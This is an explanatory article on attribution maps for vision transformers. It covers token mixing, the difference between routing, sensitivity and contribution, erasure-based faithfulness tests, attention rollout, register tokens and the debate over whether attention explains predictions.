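# Patch-level attribution maps built into vision transformers

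## What does it mean to attribute a vision transformer's prediction to image patches?

A vision transformer (ViT) is a neural network that classifies images. It cuts an image into equal square patches, turns each patch into a vector, and combines information across the vectors before a classifier makes the prediction. Attribution scores each patch (or each pixel) by its importance to a particular prediction. These scores form an attribution map, also called a saliency map, which is usually shown as a heat map over the image.

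The main reason to want such a map is that a classifier can give the right answer based on the wrong evidence. Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Metonymy in vision models undermines attention-based interpretability*, cite the standard example of a network that recognises "cow" by detecting pasture. They note that, in extreme cases, such a network stays accurate even when the foreground object is removed, as long as the test images share the training images' bias. Test accuracy then doesn't reveal the fault, but a map that highlights the grass would. They also describe a chest X-ray model that should detect a disease from the affected tissue but may respond to a chest drain tube instead. Whether a map can reveal such errors depends on what happens to the patches inside the network.

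### From patches to a class score

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the standard design. Its Base model with patches of 16 × 16 pixels divides a 224 × 224 colour image into a 14 × 14 grid, which gives N = 196 patches of 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers each. A learned matrix $E$ maps each flattened patch $p_i$ to an embedding vector, which in this model also happens to have 768 dimensions.

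Attention, the operation that comes next, takes no account of order, so the network adds to each embedding a learned vector for its place in the sequence, the position embedding. At the start of training these vectors hold no information about rows and columns, and the model has to learn the layout of the image from data. In front of the patches the network also puts a class token (CLS), an extra learned vector that has no patch of its own and starts out the same for every image. The input to the first layer is therefore

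$$x_0 = [\,x_{\text{class}};\; p_1E;\; p_2E;\; \dots;\; p_NE\,] + E_{\text{pos}}$$

A token is one row of this table, i.e. the vector that represents a patch, or the class token, at a given layer.

Attention moves information between tokens. Three learned matrices turn each token $x_i$ into a query $q_i = x_iW_Q$, a key $k_i = x_iW_K$ and a value $v_i = x_iW_V$. Queries and keys only set the weights: the dot product of token *i*'s query with token *j*'s key is a raw matching score. The values are the content that moves. A softmax, which exponentiates a row of scores and divides each by their sum, turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one:

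$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i\cdot k_m/\sqrt{d_k})}, \qquad \text{output}_i = \sum_j a_{ij}\,v_j$$

or, for all tokens at once, $\text{softmax}(QK^{\top}/\sqrt{d_k})\,V$, where $d_k$ is the length of a query. The coefficient $a_{ij}$ is the attention weight. One such operation is a head. The Base model runs 12 heads side by side in each layer, each with its own matrices and $d_k = 64$, then joins their outputs and passes them through one more matrix. The whole is multi-head attention (MHA).

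A transformer block consists of attention followed by a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small two-layer network with a nonlinearity between the layers. The MLP treats every token separately, with the same parameters for all of them:

$$x'_l = x_l + \text{MHA}(x_l)$$
$$x_{l+1} = x'_l + \text{MLP}(x'_l)$$

The terms $x_l$ and $x'_l$ standing before the plus signs are the skip connections. They carry the old token forward, so that each step adds something to it and does not replace it. (A normalisation of each token precedes both steps. Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2025), in *Disentangling Visual Transformers*, leave it out of the notation, and the equations here do the same.)

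The Base model has 12 blocks. After the last block, a linear classifier takes the class token, $x_L^0$ (the superscript is the token's number), and computes a score, or logit, $s_c = w_c\cdot x_L^0 + b_c$ for each class *c*. A further softmax over the classes converts the logits into probabilities. The classifier does not use the patch tokens that leave the last block, and Schaffer, Manor and Michaeli (2026), in *The Explainability Illusion*, point out that in most ViT classifiers the training loss does not affect them. All the information the classifier receives about the image therefore comes through the class token's attention to patch tokens in earlier layers.

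With 197 tokens, 12 heads and 12 blocks, a vision transformer produces about 5.6 million attention weights for a single image, while a patch-level map has only 196 numbers, one per patch.

### How the patches mix

Suppose an image has only three patches, showing sky, a cow and grass, with initial tokens *s*, *c* and *g*. Let there be one head whose value matrix leaves vectors unchanged, and ignore the MLP for a moment. If the cow token puts attention weight 0.6 on itself, 0.3 on the grass and 0.1 on the sky, then the first block turns it into

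$$c' = c + (0.6c + 0.3g + 0.1s) = 1.6c + 0.3g + 0.1s$$

A fifth of the total weight in the cow's token now belongs to other patches. The other two tokens change in the same way, say to $1.5g + 0.3s + 0.2c$ for grass and $1.5s + 0.4g + 0.1c$ for sky. A second block with the same attention weights then makes the cow token $2.63c + 0.97g + 0.40s$, which lowers the cow's own share to about 66%. The token still occupies the cow's place in the grid, so if the class token now takes all its information from that place, a map drawn by position will credit the cow with all of the evidence, even though about a third of it came from grass and sky. This error matters to someone trying to find out whether the classifier relies on pasture.

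The MLP makes attribution even harder because it is not linear. Consider a hidden unit that outputs only the amount by which its input exceeds 1. If the cow patch and the grass patch each supply 0.6, the unit outputs 0.2, but either patch alone would have produced nothing. One can split the 0.2 equally or assign it all to whichever patch one adds second, and nothing in the network determines which is correct. Jeanneret and colleagues call a token local if it results from processing a single patch without influence from anything else. In a standard ViT, patch tokens are local only until the first attention step. After that, token mixing spreads information between patches, so a token no longer describes its own patch alone.

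How much tokens mix in trained networks is partly an open question. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (Brunner, Liu and colleagues, 2019) measured this in BERT, a 12-layer language model that uses the same kind of block on pieces of words. The study took the gradient of each hidden token with respect to every input token and normalised the sizes of these gradients to sum to one. The median share of the input token at the same position was 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the last. That input token was still usually the largest single contributor, though it was not in 18% of cases at the sixth layer and 30% in the last two. A learned linear map followed by a nearest-neighbour search could still recover 93% of the original tokens from the final layer. A token can therefore remain identifiable even when most of the influence on it comes from other tokens.

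The evidence from images is somewhat more reassuring. In *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021) compared tokens in the final block of a ViT with input patches from all over the image, using a statistic that measures how similarly two sets of vectors arrange the same examples. Tokens from the interior of the grid were most similar to their own patch, while tokens at the border also resembled other border patches. Raghu and colleagues attribute this to the skip connections, which preserve much of the early representation. Localisation was clearly weaker when they trained a ViT to classify from the average of its patch tokens instead of from a class token. They also found that some heads gather information from across the image even in the lowest layers, and that all heads do so in the highest layers.

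Similarity computed over thousands of images shows that a token's own patch dominates on average. An attribution map, however, describes one image, and the average does not limit how much information a token carries from other patches in that image. *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026) is more pessimistic, holding that attention spreads information widely enough for a single token to reflect much of the input. *SAP-ViT* (2026), which proposes a patch-based classifier for medical images, notes that an influential token's location at the output therefore need not match the image region its influence came from.

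### Routing, sensitivity and contribution

Even with no mixing, "this patch was important" can refer to at least three things: where the model draws information from (routing), how much the score would move if the patch changed slightly (sensitivity), or how much the patch added to the score (contribution).

The three-patch image shows how far these can diverge. Let the class token attend once to the initial tokens, with weights 0.7 for sky, 0.2 for cow and 0.1 for grass, and let the classifier for "cow" read 0, 4 and 6 from the three values. Apart from a constant, the logit is

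$$0.7\times0 + 0.2\times4 + 0.1\times6 = 0 + 0.8 + 0.6 = 1.4$$

Maps of routing, contribution and sensitivity can rank patches differently and still all be correct about the same computation. Here, the routing map peaks on the sky, which added nothing, while the contribution map ranks the cow first. Suppose that the cow's 4 is the output of a saturated function, so making the pixels slightly lighter or darker doesn't change it, while the grass's 6 varies steeply with the shade of green. With the attention weights held fixed, a sensitivity map then ranks the grass first and gives the cow zero.

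Heat-maps of attention weights fall under routing, though people have often read more into them. Mondal and Jagtap (2026), in *In Transformer We Trust?*, a review of transformer failure modes, describe the intuitive assumption behind these maps, that the weight on an input represents how important that input is. The assumption fails in the example above because the weight does not reflect the value it multiplies.

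The difference between sensitivity and contribution is easiest to see in a linear model, $f(x) = \sum_i w_ix_i$. The model's sensitivity to feature *i* is the gradient $w_i$, whatever the feature's value, while the feature's contribution is the product $w_ix_i$ (*Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, 2026). *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) illustrates this with two investments, the second of which returns about ten times as much per unit as the first. A decision about where to invest the next unit of money should use the gradient. But if the first investment holds 1,000 units returning 1 each and the second holds 10 units returning 10 each (figures chosen here for illustration), the first has earned 1,000 and the second 100. An explanation of past income should therefore rank the first investment higher.

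The confusion also shows up in experiments. In a regression example in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024), plain gradients consistently gave features with linear effects a relevance of about one, regardless of how much each contributed to the prediction.

Someone asking why the network answered "cow" usually wants to know each patch's contribution, meaning the signed amount that the model's own computation adds to a class logit because of that patch. A negative contribution counts against the class. Contribution is also the most demanding of the three claims. It requires a baseline, because the amount added has to be measured relative to something. Multiplying the input by the gradient implicitly uses an all-zero input as the baseline, so a feature near zero gets almost no credit however steep the slope. And wherever a nonlinearity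 has combined several patches, as with the disputed 0.2, the total does not determine how much each patch contributed.

### Faithful maps and plausible maps

Plausibility and faithfulness are two further measures of a map's quality, and they are easy to confuse. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction. A neat outline around the cow is plausible, but it is unfaithful if the classifier used the pasture. Its neatness then makes it more harmful, because it reassures a user who was looking for this very fault. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a prediction of reoffending with an explanation and believes that the explanation shows the model's reasoning. They argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation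 may be the worst case in that situation.

Nobody can therefore establish that maps are faithful by looking at them and approving of them. Jacovi and Goldberg would keep human judgement of an explanation's quality out of the evaluation, because a person who could tell whether a map matches the model's reasoning would already understand the model and not need the map. They treat a heat-map as a claim that some parts of the input matter more than others, which one can test by erasing those parts, as insertion and deletion scores do for images. These tests are indirect, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem, because the available proxies rest on different assumptions and their results can vary between tasks and models. Jacovi and Goldberg expect no explanation to be perfectly faithful and ask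 for degrees of faithfulness instead of a yes or no, which seems the sensible standard for maps as well.

Broadly, a map can be computed post hoc or built into the model. Post-hoc methods compute a map for a model that wasn't designed to provide one. Among these, attention-based methods combine attention weights across heads and layers, gradient methods differentiate the class score with respect to the input or internal features, and perturbation methods hide or alter parts of the image and record how the score changes. A model that is interpretable by design computes its prediction from terms that also serve as the explanation. For example, the Hindered Transformer (HiT) of Jeanneret and colleagues computes its class score as a sum of patch contributions.

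Jacovi and Goldberg argue that claims of inherent interpretability need verifying by the same tests that post-hoc methods face, even though the second route looks safer because it has no separate procedure that could misdescribe the model. They point out that researchers once considered attention itself inherently interpretable, until later experiments cast doubt on its faithfulness.

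## How can one test whether an attribution map is faithful to the model?

Researchers usually test a map by erasure, using insertion and deletion scores. They also check whether the map changes when they destroy what the model has learned, and they test maps on images where they know in advance which regions matter.

### Insertion and deletion

Insertion starts from an image without its content and puts the patches back. Jeanneret and colleagues, who use it to evaluate HiT, proceed as follows:

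1. Rank the patches by the map for the class that the model predicts on the intact image.
2. Make a copy of the image in which a fill, either zeros or a blurred version of the image, stands in for every patch.
3. Restore the original patches, the most important first, and record the probability of that class after each step.
4. Average the curves of all test images and take the area under the average, with the restored share of the image on the horizontal axis.

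Deletion starts from the intact image and replaces patches with the fill, again beginning with the most important. In a notation close to that of *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), with $u_k$ for the *k* highest-ranked patches and $x_0$ for the fill, the two curves are

$$\text{del}_k = f(x \text{ with } x_i = x_0 \text{ for } i \in u_k), \qquad \text{ins}_k = f(x \text{ with } x_i = x_0 \text{ for } i \notin u_k)$$

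A good map has a large insertion area and a small deletion area. Suppose that the probability of "cow" is 0, 0.6, 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0 as successive quarters of the image return. Joining the points with straight lines gives an area of

$$0.25\times\left(\tfrac{0}{2} + 0.6 + 0.8 + 0.9 + \tfrac{1.0}{2}\right) = 0.70$$

Restoring the same quarters in the order given by a worse map produces 0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.7 and 1.0, with an area of 0.40. Both curves start from the same filled image and end at the same photograph, so their areas differ only because of the order. The sizes of the importance scores don't matter, so a map that gives the cow 51% and the grass 49% scores the same as one that gives them 99% and 1%.

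The choice of fill can affect the test result. Zeros leave flat patches with hard edges, which rarely occur in photographs. *Towards Fine-Grained Interpretability* (2025) inserts patches into a blurred image instead, on the grounds that the intermediate images stay closer to natural ones. But blurring preserves color, so a classifier that relies on the green of a pasture already has that evidence before the first patch is inserted.

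Some evaluations also remove patches in ascending order of importance. With the same fill, this produces the same images as insertion, in reverse order. *What Helps—and What Hurts* (2026) removes patches from vision transformers' inputs in both orders, setting the 196 patches to zero one at a time, and subtracts the most-important-first area from the least-important-first area. On ImageNet, the standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, attention rollout (which multiplies attention matrices across layers) scores 0.27, and the paper's own method, BiCAM, scores 0.38. BiCAM also scores higher than AGCAM, a competing method, but only because it does better when the least important patches go first (0.548 against 0.530, higher being better). AGCAM does slightly better when the most important go first (0.161 against 0.165, lower being better).

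### Comparing the areas of different models

Raw areas are comparable between maps of one model, but not between models. A cautious model that never gives its predicted class more than 0.6 cannot have an insertion area above 0.6, however good its map. Jeanneret and colleagues face this problem because they compare HiT with other architectures whose probabilities have different calibration. Their remedy is to rescale the average curve *p* by its own minimum and maximum before taking the area:

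$$\tilde p(t) = \frac{p(t) - \min p}{\max p - \min p}$$

A curve with values 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6 has a raw area of 0.4125. Subtracting 0.1 and dividing by 0.5 gives 0.625, which is close to the 0.70 of the confident model above.

The rescaling removes differences that come from shifting or stretching the curve, but not differences in how sharply a model turns logits into probabilities. If the logit of the predicted class in a two-class model leads the other by 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 as successive quarters of the image are restored, the probabilities are 0.50, 0.73, 0.88, 0.95 and 0.98, and the normalised area is 0.68. Doubling every logit changes neither the model's decisions nor each quarter's share of the final lead, but it raises the normalised area to 0.81. Rescaling also hides how much the probability moved, because it stretches every curve to the full range, even one that rises only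 from 0.10 to 0.12. So a small gap in normalised area between two architectures is weak evidence that one of them has better maps.

Other corrections can contradict each other. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026), a study of pruned vision transformers (models with many of their weights removed), reports the insertion area in two ways, divided by the model's confidence on the clean image and as a gain over a random map of the same image. For pruned models that had recovered through distillation (training on another model's outputs), the gain over random maps rose by 0.05 at 70% sparsity and 0.03 at 90%, while the confidence-corrected area fell. Dividing by the starting confidence is also unreliable when that confidence is low. For that reason, *Confidence-Controlled XAI Auditing for Pedestrian Detection under Domain Shift* (2026), which studies detectors rather than classifiers, uses the divided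 score only as a diagnostic. It instead sorts the images into bins by starting confidence and compares deletion areas within each bin, a method that would be easy enough to apply to classifiers.

### Randomising the model

Some maps look convincing because they trace the outlines of objects, which an edge detector could do without using the classifier. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed a test that detects such maps. The test replaces the trained weights with random ones layer by layer, starting at the output, until all of them are random. After each step, one recomputes the map for the same image and measures its similarity to the original map, for instance by the rank correlation of the pixel scores or a structural similarity index. A companion test compares the map with that of a model trained on randomly assigned labels. According to *Back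 to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025), the tests exposed techniques whose maps depended only on the input image.

The survey *xAI-CV* (2025) draws the usual conclusion that an attribution method is unreliable if its map doesn't change when the model's weights are randomised. Some similarity is acceptable, because a blank corner of the image may contribute little under any weights. But if the map for "cow" stays the same after the network has lost the ability to recognise cows, the map cannot show how the network recognised one.

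Passing the test shows much less. It shows that the map depends on the model, but not that the map describes the model correctly. In the three-patch example, the routing map peaked on a sky patch that added nothing to the logit, yet it would pass because random weights would change it too. Reversing the ranking of a perfectly faithful map would also produce a map that depends on the weights just as strongly but is wrong about every image.

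### Images with a known answer

A better test would compare the map with the parts of the image the model used. Nobody knows these parts for photographs, but one can build images for which they are almost known.

For *FunnyBirds*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) rendered 50 species of cartoon birds, each with a unique combination of beak, wings, feet, eyes and tail. The renderer can redraw any bird without its beak, showing the background where the beak was. To make the model familiar with birds with missing parts, Hesse and colleagues removed between zero and five parts at random from the birds in half of the training images, and counted every species compatible with the remaining parts as a correct answer.

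Their single-deletion test removes one part at a time and records how far the logit of the target class falls. It then compares the ranking of these drops with the ranking of the parts by total attribution, using Spearman's rank correlation $\rho$, and averages over *N* test images:

$$SD = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\rho_n$$

A score of 1 means the rankings always agree, and 0.5 means they are unrelated. A separate test of target sensitivity uses maps for two other species, each of which shares two parts with the bird in the image, and checks whether each map favours the two parts that its species shares. Guessing would score about 0.5. Hesse and colleagues obtained the scores below for a ViT-B/16, the Base model with 16-pixel patches. The rank correlation is $2\,SD - 1$.

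| Method | How it computes the map | Single deletion | Mean rank correlation | Target sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | hides random regions and averages the effect | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| Attention rollout | multiplies attention matrices across layers | 0.76 | 0.52 | not class-specific |
| Chefer LRP | passes the class score back through the layers | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.95 |
| Grad-CAM | weights internal features by the gradient | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.48 |
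| Integrated gradients | sums gradients from a baseline to the image | 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.91 |
| Input × gradient | multiplies each pixel by its gradient | 0.51 | 0.02 | 0.67 |

Input × gradient equals the contribution exactly in a linear model, but here it is almost useless for ordering the parts by importance. Rollout does well on single deletion even though it produces the same map whichever species is being explained. Small differences in the table mean little, because retraining the ViT changed the single-deletion score of integrated gradients by 0.03. Hesse and colleagues found that every method they examined was weak on correctness, on convolutional networks as well. The maps tended to find the important parts but did not reliably show which mattered more.

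The ground truth also has limits. Removing parts one at a time assumes that each affects the model's output independently, and Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that this may not be true of the real model. If either the beak or the tail is enough to identify a species, removing just one changes little, so both look unimportant. A map that is faithful for cartoon birds also may not be faithful for photographs.

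A test that is easier to run uses a grid of photographs. The experimenter tiles four images of different classes into one picture, requests the map for one class, and measures what share of the positive attribution lies in the matching tile. Uniform attribution would give 0.25. A method that ignores the class also averages 0.25, because its shares for the four classes must add up to one. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2025) used a strict version that counts only pixels certain to stay among the most important under small amounts of noise. On ViT-B/16, with maps computed at the final layer, RISE kept the best balance of localisation and robustness where other methods failed. Although the tiles are real photographs, the grid as a whole is an unusual image. In a standard ViT, the tokens of one tile can also carry information from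 another.

A common test uses the object's location as ground truth and rewards maps that point to it, but even a perfect score would show only that a map is plausible, not that it is faithful to the model. Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) show in *Does Explainability Transfer?* that this kind of test also saturates easily. Their pointing game counts a hit when the map's highest pixel falls inside the object's bounding box, and random points already scored 0.61 because the boxes are large. Grad-CAM reached 0.93 on ViT-B/16, although only 56% of its attribution lay inside the object's exact silhouette.

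### How far the erasure scores can be trusted

The most common criticism of insertion and deletion is that they give the model images unlike any in its training data. If the probability of "cow" collapses when half the patches turn black, the cause may be the lost evidence or the unfamiliar image. Picard and colleagues measured how unusual partly erased images were for a ResNet-50, a convolutional network, by the distance between each image's features and those of its nearest neighbour among reference images. On average, about 80% of the insertion score came from images outside the normal range. Most of the deletion score came from images within that range, because deletion starts with the intact image and the probability has often fallen before the damage becomes extreme.

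Anani and colleagues found a case where the damage done by deleting pixels seems to have produced the good score. On a ResNet-18, plain gradients taken at the final layer located the right tile of a grid no better than chance, yet deleting the pixels they marked sharply reduced the model's confidence. The maps consisted of a regular lattice, and Anani and colleagues suspect that removing this lattice from the image disrupts the prediction regardless of where the evidence lies.

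One reply is to find a better fill, but Picard and colleagues explain why this is hard. Among the existing fills they tried, those that removed more information also made the images stranger. Most were not neutral, since the model confidently predicted some class for an image made only of fill. Filling the gaps with a generative model fails in the cases that matter most. If a classifier recognises huskies by snow, the generative model replaces the snow with more snow. Picard and colleagues propose optimising an image until the features entering the model's last layer are zero, then using that image as the fill. This gave a better trade-off, but each model needs its own fill and the optimiser may not find the best one.

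In a vision transformer, one can also remove a patch by dropping its token from the sequence, which requires no fill. Picard and colleagues cite earlier work that found the problem of removing information slightly better posed for ViTs for this reason. FunnyBirds addresses the problem by training on images of incomplete birds, but an auditor of an existing model has no control over its training.

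The linear model of the previous section shows that the results would depend on the fill even if every image were natural. Setting feature *i* to zero removes its contribution $w_ix_i$, so a zero fill favours methods that rank features by this product. Picard and colleagues prove that input × gradient, integrated gradients, RISE and occlusion (which hides one region at a time) are then all optimal. If the fill instead adds random noise to the feature, the expected change is proportional to $w_i$ whatever the value of $x_i$, so the ranking depends on the plain gradient. Some of the disagreement between fills therefore arises because a zero fill tests for contribution and a noise fill for sensitivity, not because of measurement error. Someone who wants to know what each patch added has a reason to prefer a fill that represents its absence.

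That defence only partly holds for deep networks. Picard and colleagues evaluated 6,000 explanations for a ViT with nine fills and found that the deletion ranking of methods was as unreliable as on the ResNet-50, while the insertion ranking was slightly unstable. Others had proposed subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score to fix this, but the ResNet ranking still depended on the fill. Recent evaluations use more than one fill or test. *Learn to Rank* (2026) averages its scores over black, mean-colour and blurred fills, while *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) adds tests with ROAD, which fills gaps by noisy interpolation, and removes pixels in both orders. Averaging makes it harder to choose a fill that favours a particular method, but it still combines scores that measure different things.

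A map can do well on insertion and badly on deletion without being wrong, because insertion measures whether the top-ranked patches are sufficient and deletion measures whether they are necessary. Suppose that either the cow or the pasture alone is enough for the model to answer "cow", and that the map ranks the cow first. Restoring the cow then raises the probability at once, but deleting it changes nothing as long as the pasture remains. In *On the Faithfulness of Vision Transformer Explanations*, Wu, Kang and colleagues (2024) object to cumulative removal itself. The lowest-ranked tenth of the pixels is removed only after the other nine tenths, so the test doesn't show what that tenth does on its own. They report that the common erasure metrics fail to separate some advanced methods from random maps, and they propose SaCo, a metric that perturbs each group of pixels separately.

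The scores agree only in part, which is unsurprising given how many choices they leave open. Across three vision transformers and ten methods, Wu and colleagues found an average rank correlation of 0.48 among four established erasure metrics. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a survey, observes that rankings by insertion, deletion, ROAD and ROAR usually disagree. ROAR retrains the model on erased images, so it tests a different model. Rankings also transfer poorly between architectures. Nishankar and colleagues ranked methods by the pointing game on eight networks, and the rankings correlated at only 0.35 on average. In the same benchmark, another erasure score, faithfulness correlation, hardly distinguished the methods, but it used only 20 perturbations per image.

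A high score is even weaker evidence if someone has optimised for it. The survey describes Fake-CAM, a deliberately absurd map that beat leading methods on the existing metrics. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) optimises the insertion curve directly and then inspects the model's hidden computation, because a high area under the insertion curve shows only that the retained pixels are enough to drive the model's confidence along that particular sequence of images. The model may reach the same answer from a third of the patches as from all of them, but through different internal computations. This objection is weaker for a map like HiT's, which comes from the terms of the class score itself and is not found by searching for a ranking that does well on insertion.

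## Why are attention weights unreliable as explanations?

Suppose that one head in the last block of a vision transformer gives patch A an attention weight of 0.8 and patch B a weight of 0.2. If A's value vector adds 0.1 to the logit for "cow" per unit of weight and B's adds 2.0, the contributions are

$$0.8\times0.1 = 0.08 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.2\times2.0 = 0.40$$

B supplies five sixths of the total, yet a heat map of the weights makes A look four times as important. If A's 0.1 were −0.5 instead, its contribution would be −0.40. That would cancel B's contribution, so the most attended patch would count against "cow". The heat map would stay the same, because the weights come from queries and keys, and only the values would differ.

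More generally, if one leaves out the MLP and the normalisation, a head in the last block adds to the logit of class *c*

$$\sum_j a_{0j}\,\big(w_c\cdot v_jW_O\big)$$

where token 0 is the class token and $W_O$ is this head's part of the matrix that combines the heads. An attention map displays the first factor, $a_{0j}$. The factor in brackets holds the sign and much of the size of the contribution, and it is the only one that depends on the class. If the classifier for "sheep" reads 1.5 from A and 0.1 from B, the contributions to "sheep" are 1.20 and 0.02. The same weights then rank the patches correctly for "sheep" and wrongly for "cow". An ordinary ViT computes one set of weights per image for all its classes, so a map of these weights cannot show why the model preferred one class to another.

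The formula also leaves out the MLP after attention, which can shrink, cancel or reverse what a patch has just added to the class token. Nor does it account for the fact that, by the last block, the token at A's position also contains information from other patches.

Multiplying each attention weight by the length of its value vector would help with the original example if B's vector is much longer than A's. But length is never negative, so the product can't show that a patch lowers a class's logit. A long vector also adds nothing to the logit if it is perpendicular to the classifier's weight vector for that class.

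### Attention rollout

Abnar and Zuidema proposed attention rollout in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (2020) to deal with the mixing of tokens. It averages the attention matrices of all heads in a layer, adds the identity matrix to represent the skip connection, and multiplies the results across layers:

$$\hat A^{(l)} = \tfrac12\big(\bar A^{(l)} + I\big), \qquad R = \hat A^{(L)}\hat A^{(L-1)}\cdots\hat A^{(1)}$$

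Here $\bar A^{(l)}$ is the average over the heads of layer *l*, and the factor of one half keeps each row summing to one. The map is the class token's row of *R*, without the entry for the class token.

In the three-patch example of the first section, the cow token put attention weights of 0.6 on itself, 0.3 on the grass and 0.1 on the sky. Its row of $\hat A$ is therefore 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05. The grass and sky tokens take 0.10 and 0.05 from the cow in their own rows. After two blocks, the cow patch's share of the cow token is

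$$0.80\times0.80 + 0.15\times0.10 + 0.05\times0.05 = 0.6575$$

which is the 66% that came from following the vectors themselves. If the class token then attends only to the cow's position, rollout divides the credit among cow, grass and sky as 66%, 24% and 10%. A map of the last layer's weights would give the cow everything.

Rollout is exact here because the example has one head, a value matrix that leaves vectors unchanged and no MLP. In a trained network it still corrects for mixing to some extent, but it has the other faults of attention weights. It does not use the value vectors, so it also ranks A above B, and it omits the MLPs. No entry of *R* is negative, so no patch can count against a class. The map is also the same for every class.

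Attention rollout also makes two assumptions. Averaging the heads gives each one the same influence, including heads whose output hardly affects the prediction. Adding the identity matrix assumes that the old token and the new information from attention always matter equally, but one of the two vectors may be much longer than the other.

### Artefact tokens and registers

Each row of attention weights must sum to one, so a head has to distribute its full weight across the patches even when none of them contains anything useful to it. In many large vision transformers, some of that weight goes to patches of empty background.

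Darcet, Oquab and colleagues found in *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (2023) that a small number of patch tokens, mostly in uniform areas of the image, develop far larger norms than the others as they pass through the network. These high-norm tokens, or artefacts, retain less information about their own position and pixels than ordinary patch tokens do, but a simple classifier can predict the image's class from them more accurately. Darcet and colleagues conclude that the network reuses the tokens of redundant patches to store information about the whole image.

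On an attention map, such tokens appear as isolated bright spots, for instance in a clear sky. The class token does draw information from those positions, but much of what these tokens hold came from elsewhere in the image, so a bright spot in the sky doesn't mean the model found evidence for "cow" there.

The proposed remedy is to add register tokens, extra learned tokens that, like the class token, have no patch of their own. The network can use them as storage, and the classifier discards them at the end. Models retrained with registers no longer had the outliers among their patch tokens, and their attention maps were smoother. Darcet and colleagues had found artefacts in DINOv2 (trained on images alone), OpenCLIP (images with captions) and DeiT-III (images with class labels), but not in the original DINO. Jiang, Dravid and colleagues, in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*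 (2025), found them in OpenCLIP and DINOv2 models trained without registers, traced them to a small set of neurons, and moved the large activations to an added token without retraining the model.

Whether a model shows artefacts depends on its training as well as its size, so it makes sense to check the norms of the patch tokens before reading an attention map. Registers do not make the weights better measures of contribution. They can even make a map over patches less complete, because the map leaves out the class token's attention to the registers, which also got their information from patches.

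### The dispute over language models

The debate over whether attention explains predictions began with text classifiers. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) mainly studied a recurrent network that reads a text in both directions, so each word's vector can carry information from all the other words. A single attention layer then takes a weighted average of these vectors, and an output layer makes the prediction. Jain and Wallace reasoned that if the attention weights explain predictions, the weights should agree with other measures of importance, and different weights should lead to different predictions.

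Jain and Wallace measured agreement with Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and averages 0 for unrelated ones. On IMDb film reviews, attention had a correlation of about 0.37 with the gradient and about 0.30 with the effect of leaving a word out. On newsgroup posts about hockey and baseball, its correlation with the gradient was only about 0.1. With a simpler encoder that processes each word separately, the correlation with the gradient was about 0.65 on both datasets. Jain and Wallace suspect that the recurrent encoder causes the low agreement, because it computes weights from vectors that other words have influenced, and the map then assigns these weights to single words. If they are right, the problem is greater in a vision transformer, because every layer mixes information between patches.

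"Attention is not Explanation" tested how much the weights affect a model's prediction in two ways, keeping the word vectors fixed. The first test shuffled the weights 100 times and recorded the median change in the prediction, which was often small even when the original weights had singled out a few words. The second searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that changed the prediction by no more than 0.01. For one negative review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the alternative weights highlighted "was", yet the model's output was 0.01 both times. However, when the model predicted diabetes from a hospital discharge summary, changing the weights did change the prediction, probably because a few words strongly indicate the diagnosis.

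In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) ran a test that attention should have found easier to pass. They tested only whether the weights rank the vectors entering the attention layer by importance. Mixing doesn't affect this test, because it doesn't require tracing each vector back to its original word. They set a weight to zero, rescaled the others to sum to one, and ran the output layer again.

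In Serrano and Smith's experiments, removing the vector with the highest weight nearly always changed the output more than removing a random one, but the difference was often close to zero, even when the two weights were 0.4 apart. In a model that attends to sentences, neither removal changed the predicted class in 84% to 90% of test documents, depending on the dataset. Serrano and Smith then removed vectors in ranked order, highest first, until the predicted class changed. For ten of the 16 models whose encoders mix words, ranking by the gradient with respect to each weight required fewer removals than ranking by the weights themselves in more than half of the documents. They conclude that attention is a noisy predictor of importance. Their results also suggest that mixing is not the only problem, which is consistent with the two-patch example.

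Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They accept the correlation results but object to the search for alternative weights, because Jain and Wallace chose new weights separately for each text without checking whether any trained attention layer would produce them. An average IMDb review has 179 tokens, and the model reduces them to a single number, so it is unsurprising that many sets of weights give the same result. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argue that one explanation does not become false because another exists.

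They first checked whether the models needed attention by fixing all the weights to be equal. On AG News, the F1 score (a measure of classification accuracy) barely fell, from 0.964 to 0.960, while on the diabetes records it fell from 0.775 to 0.706. They excluded the two news datasets because "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". They also trained eight models from different random starting points to see how much attention varies with the starting point alone. It varied a lot for records without diabetes, which makes the large changes that Jain and Wallace achieved there less impressive.

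To replace the search over single texts, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a whole second model to imitate the first one's predictions with different attention. For each text, its loss was

$$\mathcal{L} = \text{TVD}(\hat y_a, \hat y_b) - \lambda\,\text{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b)$$

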